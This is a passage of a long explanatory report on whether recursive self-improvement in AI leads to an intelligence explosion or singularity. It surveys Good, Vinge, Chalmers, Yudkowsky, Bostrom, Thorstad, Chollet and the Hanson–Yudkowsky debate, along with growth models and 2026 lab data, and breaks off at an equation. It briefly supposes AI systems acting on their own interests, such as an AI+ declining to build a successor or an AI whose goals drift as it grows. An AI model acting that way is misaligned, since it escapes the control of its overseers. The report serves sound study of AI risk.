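# Does recursive self-improvement lead to a technological singularity? The arguments and the evidence

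## What is being claimed: self-improvement, singularity and attractor

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding and control. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is the mechanism most often proposed for it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" is the process it drives, and the singularity is the end state. The dispute is over how reliably each step leads to the next, since AI could help to build better AI without causing an explosion, and an explosion could stop well short of a singularity.

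### From Good's machine to the singularity

The modern argument comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations leave out this condition. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

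Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. The present debate is mostly about systems that do some parts of AI research well and others badly. Good also doesn't say how much better each machine is than the one before or how long it takes to build, and most of the later argument is about those two numbers.

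Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent successors, each on a shorter time scale. He chose the word because he expected a point at which "our models must be discarded". He cites Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an "essential singularity" towards which accelerating technology seemed to be heading. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, whereas superhuman intelligence was the core of Vinge's idea. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, an estimate based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In books published in 1999 and 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil widened the claim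 into a general law of accelerating change in technology and evolution.

Economists have since defined "singularity" in several ways, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects their definitions. Robin Hanson used the word in 2008 for an overwhelming break with past trends, after which the world economy might double in a week to a month instead of fifteen years. For Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, writing in 2019, it meant machine intelligence or output growing without bound in finite time. William Nordhaus set the threshold in 2021 at economic growth of 20% a year. Such growth would be extraordinary, but the economy would still take almost four years to double, and its size would always remain finite. Someone could therefore expect Nordhaus's singularity and consistently think the 2019 version impossible.

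### The feedback loop in present-day AI research

Following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change in how a model learns would save computing power. The researcher describes the idea to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself. The agent writes the code, starts small training runs with and without the change, fixes what crashes and reports the results. People then judge whether the gain is real and whether the change belongs in the next large training run. If it does, the next model needs less computing power to train or is more capable, and researchers can give it a somewhat harder job next time. The generation time is the time one cycle of this loop takes.

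The agents do much more execution than planning. At OpenAI in August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced, while coding, technical help and the monitoring of runs had all grown since January. Agents also still needed steering. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lagged well behind them at choosing goals.

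Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, found three uses of the term. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and they wrote that "we are not there yet". Clark has separately distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity compounds.

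Another distinction goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". As Zhang and colleagues retell it, a system improves itself recursively only if it gets better at making improvements, not just at its tasks. A program that searches for a better network design with a search method that never changes does not meet this condition.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. In the loop just described, a company's people, chips and older models together produce a new model. No model rewrites itself, so if anything improves itself, it is the company.

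This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in its widest sense, to mean a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, with or without people in the loop. In that sense it already exists, and the contested question is how strong it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the stronger claim that AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. The condition about outside inputs matters because AI companies have been buying more computing power every year, so an upward bend in a chart of AI progress may be the result of higher spending.

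An *intelligence explosion* here means a self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability, whatever finally ends it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for growth to infinity in finite time. Full autonomy does not determine whether an explosion occurs. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow down because good ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in response to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

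### Three ways for growth to run away

Suppose some measure of AI capability takes twelve months to double, then six months to double again. Growth could continue in very different ways from there. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, with ordinary exponential growth in the first row for comparison.

| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
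| Exponential growth | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | The same for ever |
| Infinity in finite time | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Infinite at month 24 |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | Ever faster, always finite |
| Fast rise to a plateau | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 10 | never | Level |

In the second row, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times sum to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This produces a mathematical singularity, a date at which the modelled quantity exceeds every bound. In the third row, the doubling times are 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. They also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no such date. Aghion, Jones and Jones call the pattern in the second row a Type II growth explosion and the pattern in the third row a Type I growth explosion.

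The difference is mathematically real but may not matter in practice. After five years the third row has been through about 82 doublings, which multiplies the starting level by roughly a 5 followed by 24 zeros. Some physical limit would stop the growth long before that. When a model of the real world contains a singularity, it is sensible to assume that the model stops applying at some earlier date, and useful to ask what governs the system from then on.

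One answer, shown in the last row, is that growth accelerates and then reaches a limit. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is likely, because the strength of each feedback can change as capability rises, so acceleration at one moment does not imply that it will continue indefinitely. The plateau can still be high. In the table, the system passes 32 times its starting level in under three years and levels off above that, and people living through such growth might well call it a singularity.

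The last three rows are identical at month 18. The third doubling takes three months in two of them and four in the other, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. An observed acceleration is therefore compatible with all three outcomes, and telling them apart requires knowing what is driving the growth.

### What an attractor is

An attractor is a state, or a steady pattern of growth, that a system moves towards from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which comes to rest there wherever on the side it starts and rolls back if nudged. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at rest, but the top is not an attractor because the lightest push sends the marble away for good.

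A curve that shoots to infinity fails this test because the system has no state to settle into, and disturbances grow instead of dying away. If two AI projects both follow the second row of the table but one starts a month late, the late one is still at about 24 times its starting level as the leader approaches month 24 and grows without limit. The gap between them therefore also grows without limit. Many different starting points may still lead to this kind of blow-up, but that is a claim about thresholds (how strong the feedback must be before growth runs away), and it needs different evidence from a claim that a system settles somewhere.

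A high plateau can be an attractor in the strict sense. If hardware or physical law caps what AI can do, early and late projects reach the same level, and losing a data centre only delays a project. A steady growth rate can also be an attractor. A country's growth rate behaves like the marble if it is 2% a year, falls during a war and then returns to 2%.

People also use "attractor" more loosely, for an outcome towards which competition pushes everyone. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first. Favaro and Clark describe the same pressure from inside Anthropic. They think it would probably be good to slow down if that gained time, but worry that a slowdown might only let the least cautious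 developers catch up. They expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

OpenAI has published a small example of a system absorbing a disturbance. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This example covers one week at one firm that imposed the restriction itself, so it provides little evidence about what a treaty could do. Even if the social argument is right, it explains only why many actors would keep trying to close the self-improvement loop. How much capability they gain for the effort depends on the technology.

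### The yardsticks

*Compute* is computing power, which companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Better methods let companies do more with the same compute. In an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains that a "4x compute multiplier" lets a company use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to need 100. Such multipliers are the main way AI research could speed up further AI research without new chips.

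A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model is given a real bug report and must write a code change that fixes the problem. Once models score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer shows further progress.

Two measures are meant to avoid this problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It does not mean how long the AI runs. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour ones. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that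 the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks.

The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose in a straight line from September 2024, by 14 points a year, over much the same period in which time horizons were doubling every few months. Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to grow super-exponentially, because a system with the planning and error-correction skills for a task of several weeks should also cope with one of several months. Time horizons could even become infinite without a dramatic change in ability, since a system of finite intelligence would have an unlimited time horizon if it never lost track of its task.

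### When an extrapolation is unwarranted

An extrapolation is unwarranted when it extends a fitted curve beyond the range in which the causes of the curve operate. Going past the last data point does not by itself make it unwarranted, since every forecast does that.

Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on the assumed growth trend. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* compares three trends with the same kind of data: a doubling every seven months, a doubling every three and a half months, and a fast phase that slows to a seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. Starting from twelve hours in early 2026, two years of the slow trend lead to tasks of about three working weeks, while two years of the fast trend lead to about eight working months. The longest measured horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models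 by up to 20%, because the test suite was running out of tasks hard enough for them.

More precise measurements would not settle which trend to extend. Epoch AI dates its own faster trend from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fast doubling should end if that technique gave AI a single large improvement whose effect runs out, but there is reason to expect it to continue if the technique keeps producing improvements.

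Favaro and Clark concede that their exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. They think this is unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same curve and none has bent. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential until shortly before the bend. An explanation of what causes the growth, and of where that cause might stop working, would help. Vinge gave one for his own forecast in 1993, writing that the hardware trend would continue only if people could automate design work as it grew more complex. If they could not, the curves would level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with some very powerful hardware and no way to improve it further.

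## Philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion, and the objections

Good argued that machine intelligence could keep growing because better machines would design better machines. Later writers have broken his argument into separate steps, so critics can identify which step they think fails. Most of the disagreement is about how large each improvement would be compared with the one before.

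### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument the form that most philosophical critics now address. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguished three levels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then reasoned:

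1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line is qualified by "absent defeaters", and the time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers uses "singularity" for a rapid rise to AI++ through machines building better machines. Nothing has to become infinite, so a fast rise to a high plateau would count.

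Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, people would still find it in their own past, because planets where it never evolved have no observers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) agreed to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument. Some philosophers deny that a simulated brain would really think, but Chalmers sets that dispute aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that produces superintelligent work will change the world whether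 or not it really thinks.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people can improve the method that built the AI to get a more intelligent one. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve it to produce geniuses. A more accurate brain simulation still only simulates the same brain. Engineers can improve machine learning, however, with better algorithms and longer training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

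The step from AI+ to AI++ is a stricter version of Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount. If the extra intelligence lets it design a machine that is better again by at least the same amount, that machine can do the same, and enough such steps lead to AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that whenever a system's intelligence increases, its ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only needs to hold for one kind of AI, over the number of steps that superintelligence requires, perhaps a hundred.

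The argument also does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Chalmers restates it for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Better programmers could write AI systems that program better still. People would care about the result only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improved along with programming, and Chalmers treats that as an open question.

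A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It may be a matter of circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or of motivation, if nobody wants to build the next system or somebody prevents it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that "absent defeaters" excludes anything that may get in the way, and that Chalmers would not define his terms. The published paper includes definitions, which make the exception narrower than Pigliucci suggests. If AI+ lacked the ability to design anything better, that would not be a defeater, and the argument would be wrong. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could be classified either way. A lack of chips, for example, could keep a machine from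 using its ability or mean that it never had the ability.

### Endless improvement with a finite total

If the first AI+ scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and each machine builds a successor that scores 10% higher, the scores run 110, 121, 133, 146 and so on, passing 10,000 after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, 120.6, 121.0 and so on. This is Chalmers's own example of how the proportionality thesis might fail. Every machine still builds a better one, but no score ever reaches 121.4.

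Gains can also shrink more slowly. If they are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number), the score grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. In all three cases each system can build a better one, but only the first case resembles an explosion.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of exponentially shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already excludes such a series, because it defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount δ. This answers the logical point, but Chalmers has no proof that machines meeting the definition will keep appearing.

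If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the speed of growth still depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes two years, intelligence grows exponentially and takes 98 years to rise a hundredfold. Chalmers also considers the case where each machine is twice as fast as its maker. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. He accepts that physical law would prevent this, but thinks the process could still push speed and intelligence close to whatever the limits are.

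At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the flaw may be that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that human brains can absorb only so much. AI design may well differ in both respects, but that still needs to be shown.

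### Yudkowsky on returns and human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats proportionality as a question about investment. A system can use its thinking ability to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which add to that ability. He calls the resulting gain the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it sustains itself. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same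 k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for Fermi to shut the reaction down.

Yudkowsky sketches three futures for AI in these terms. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, and reinvestment soon yields little further improvement. If returns are only the natural logarithm of the work put in, for instance, a thousand units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the work raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up economic growth gradually. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each cycle is short. The comparison with a reactor is loose, as Yudkowsky says. A fixed k with a fixed cycle time produces only exponential growth, so faster-than-exponential growth requires k to rise or the cycle to shorten as the system improves.

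Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Natural selection is slow and undirected. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky argues that if each further gain in intelligence needed exponentially more design work or hardware, the later step should have taken much longer or human brains should be far larger.

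Yudkowsky's second clue is the growth of the brain. When a mutation makes thinking more efficient, an animal can do the same thinking with a smaller brain and save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. Natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design *Homo sapiens*, whereas an AI could use each improvement to look for the next. Yudkowsky expects that to turn steady progress into rapid progress.

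Nobody has a scale for comparing the gains in those two stretches of evolution, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his case involves some hand-waving. He also grants that selection for intelligence probably intensified over time, which would make the later progress less impressive. The most important objection is that the evolutionary record ends with humans. He replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply just beyond the human level, especially since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is a good reason to doubt a sharp rise just above human intelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the difficulty increases gradually, or that it rises sharply at a level a hundred times higher.

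Good's argument starts from a machine better than people at everything, but Yudkowsky removes this requirement. Natural selection produced computer scientists even though it could not write a computer science paper. A system well below human level in most respects might therefore start an intelligence explosion, if it could make and test enough improvements.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same question a simple formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, presents it:

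rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If the system does its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in step with its intelligence, then how fast it improves depends on how recalcitrance changes.

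| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence | Constant | The same amount every year |
| Stays constant | Proportional to intelligence | Exponential |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Proportional to intelligence squared | Infinite in finite time |

In Bostrom's model of the last of these cases, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He cited Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip capacity about every two years, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity keeps doubling while designers put in constant effort, the same effort produces ever larger absolute gains, so recalcitrance must be falling.

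Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, but that does not follow from Bostrom's definition. Although the effort per doubling rose, the effort per unit of improvement fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, so by the end eighteen times the effort was producing about two million times the yearly gain.

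His other, stronger objection is that a machine with twice the transistors need not be twice as intelligent. If intelligence rises much more slowly than chip capacity, the recalcitrance of intelligence could have been rising even while that of chips was falling.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI could approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, so a faster explosion would require extraordinary, sustained growth. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough.

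This is a lot for Bostrom to prove, since he thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years highly likely. Chalmers has less to prove, since he allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Doubling every two years for twenty years would be enough for his argument, provided that a thousandfold increase amounts to superintelligence.

Thorstad gives four further grounds for expecting growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the easy ones are caught. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so handing the work to machines does not remove it. The best reply is that machines could increase the number and ability of researchers. The outcome then depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than research capacity grows, and Thorstad notes that some models favourable to a singularity already include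 diminishing research productivity.

Another objection is that bottlenecks limit progress. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the whole algorithm becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks AI progress is limited in the same way, because it also depends on mining, building factories and generating power. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle, for instance by writing better algorithms for existing chips instead of waiting years for new ones. Such improvements would postpone the bottleneck, but they may run out too.

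Thorstad also points to physical limits, which have been slowing chip improvement. Chalmers replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the highest possible intelligence. A limit far above the human level would rule out infinite growth but still leave room for AI++.

The remaining reason for doubt is that performance tends to rise much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

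The weakness here is the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted that for any scale on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had. METR's time horizons are now such a measure, having risen 180-fold in two years. But spending on compute was growing too, so the rise does not by itself show high returns on the effort AI puts into AI research.

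Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, which was that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human let him design a computer, when the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything.

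These criticisms succeed against the example. Chalmers could fall back on his narrower claim that proportionality needs to hold only for one kind of system over a limited number of steps, but he would still need evidence from that range.

Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers might quickly improve the first brain simulations, train AI on more knowledge, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough for an explosion. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that AI might become able to direct its general reasoning at its own improvement. Thorstad thinks both merely restate the hope they are meant to support. AI agents now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so people can measure how AI contributes to its own improvement,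 but this does not show that rapid growth will follow.

In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but in the published abstract he calls them "undersupported". In the body of the article, he still says it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false. His arguments justify the milder verdict. They show that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established sustained explosive growth, but they don't show that it won't happen.

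A much smaller rise could also matter a great deal. If bottlenecks limited the speed-up of research to tenfold, ten years of progress at today's rate would still fit into one. At a thousandfold, a machine could complete a five-year research programme in under two days, not counting time spent waiting for experiments. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years. He argues that it would be far beyond us even if its algorithms were no better than theirs. Thorstad accepts that people can argue for dangers from AI without assuming a singularity, but he thinks they then have to work harder to explain how slower and weaker systems could cause a catastrophe. That is a fair demand of arguments for catastrophe, but it doesn't apply to the more general claim that the world would change quickly.

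### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea that a mind could improve itself in isolation. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain that grows up without language or other people does not develop an ordinary human mind. Most of what lets an educated person solve hard problems is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings is soon limited by them. Civilisation does improve itself, since science produces tools that produce more science, but Chollet thinks progress stays roughly steady because obstacles grow along with the system.

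Chalmers had answered a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who stressed embodiment and culture. He said that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can give AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems. Current AI already draws on human culture through the text it learns from, and many copies of a model can work together. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger against a lone machine that rewrites its own code than against the loop described earlier, in which people, chips and older models together produce a new model.

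Yudkowsky replies to the comparison with civilisation that all the technological progress in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design. People could use the gains from agriculture or computing to make better tools, but not to enlarge or speed up their brains, and AI might remove that restriction. He also thinks that human science wastes much of its potential, because scientists spend years at school, duplicate one another's learning and communicate through slow speech. These are reasons to expect machine research to differ from human research, but it would still depend on its surroundings. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a chip factory or a slow experiment, and the generation time cannot fall below that wait.

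### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky held the AI-Foom debate mainly in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They discussed the subject again on stage in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the debate as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean the fast, local rise he expected, in which one AI becomes far more capable than anything else around. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to his summary quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

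The economist Robin Hanson thought the AI revolution would be more like the agricultural and industrial ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view as one in which various people invent and improve technologies that others can build on. Improvements come from the whole economy, and no single project gets far ahead. Hanson still expected rapid change, with a new era in which the world economy might double in weeks, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the growth would happen.

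*What are reasonable AI fears* (Hanson, 2023) restates the case against a local explosion, in which one project pulls far ahead of all others. Hanson argues that this would require an advance that is sudden, improves a wide range of abilities and stays secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. In his full scenario, the AI also becomes an agent whose goals change radically as it grows. He put the probability of the whole combination at much less than 1%. This is not his estimate for an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, because the scenario includes far more than an acceleration in AI capability. According to the episode notes for *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he also argues that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly.

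Yudkowsky accepted that much depends on how easily improvements spread. In 2013 he compared economies with species. China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere, but chimpanzees fell further behind humans because they could not import the genes behind human intelligence. Lagging AI projects will likewise gain on the leader if they can easily copy it, and fall further behind if the leader keeps its methods secret or their systems are too different to exchange improvements. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion because he expected very high returns, which could turn a lead of a few days into a gap that rivals could not close.

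Neither Yudkowsky's picture nor Hanson's has fitted modern AI perfectly. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a reader argued that Yudkowsky had overrated clever algorithms relative to resources. According to another comment, language models cannot simply exchange what they have learned, although one can train on another's outputs. The need for resources supports Hanson's view, while the difficulty of direct exchange is closer to Yudkowsky's local scenario.

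Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson wanted to use patterns and concepts that had already worked on familiar cases. He counted four earlier jumps to faster growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated the next from those. Yudkowsky replied that a trend depends on what produces it. Moore's law describes how quickly human engineers improved chips, so there is little reason for it to hold once the engineers are much faster. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience, in about 21 hours, as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. It would be odd if such minds still took eighteen months to double the speed of a chip.

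This is a strong reason to expect the old trend to break, but it does not show what the new one will look like. Hanson was also right that Yudkowsky relied on quantities nobody had measured. But his own four transitions are a small sample, and they had very different causes. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference could justify predicting the next transition from those four. An economy-wide explosion would still be an intelligence explosion, so Hanson's argument is mainly an objection to the idea that one project would pull away from the rest.

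### Competition and the claim that the outcome is an attractor

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, with people deciding against building AI+ or somebody stopping them. The competition argument is that rivalry will overcome this reluctance. If one of two AI companies hands more of its research to machines, and the machines are faster or cheaper, its models improve sooner and the other company has to follow or lose customers and investors. Countries face a similar choice. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, their consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

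Yudkowsky adds a reason why the exact starting point may matter little. Some approaches to AI might need centuries to reach superintelligence, but civilisation will keep trying others until it finds a faster one. When superintelligence arrives therefore depends on the quickest workable approach rather than the average one. The outcome can be called an attractor in the looser sense that Vinge had in mind, because many paths lead to it and other projects continue when one fails or withdraws.

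The argument works only if automating research benefits whoever does it, and soon enough to affect their decisions. If rivals can copy every advance at once, which is closer to what Hanson describes, being first is worth less. The argument also requires several projects that are able to attempt this and have no reliable way to restrain one another. Finally, the research must be capable of producing an explosion, which incentives alone can't ensure. Centuries of competition have not produced a perpetual-motion machine, even though one would make its inventor rich.

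An agreement to stop would defeat the argument if all the rivals could verify that the others had stopped, because stopping would no longer mean falling behind. The agreement would have to cover every project capable of continuing. Chalmers raised this problem about a proposal to build an "AI Nanny", a system that would prevent further work on AI+ until people understood the risks better. A single breakaway project could get ahead before the Nanny was ready. Such a project is easier to prevent if the research needs enormous data centres than if a small group can do it on ordinary computers.

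Regulation could have the same effect, if governments could enforce it across borders and knew what to look for. Hanson has argued that people would have time to notice an AI's early growth, and that superintelligence could not explain their failure to notice because the AI would not yet have it. A critic quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replied that developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for a while afterwards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power once very capable AI exists, are feasible only if people work on them before an explosion begins.

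Chalmers suggests that the process could also stop because designers make AI+ unwilling to create successors, or because AI+ realizes that a more intelligent successor would be against its interests. A single system that strongly wanted to build a better one could be enough to restart the process if no other AI+ existed yet, but existing AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

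## Mathematical models: when growth explodes, settles or levels off

Good's argument left open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. Mathematical models put numbers on both and work out the consequences. The simplest is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

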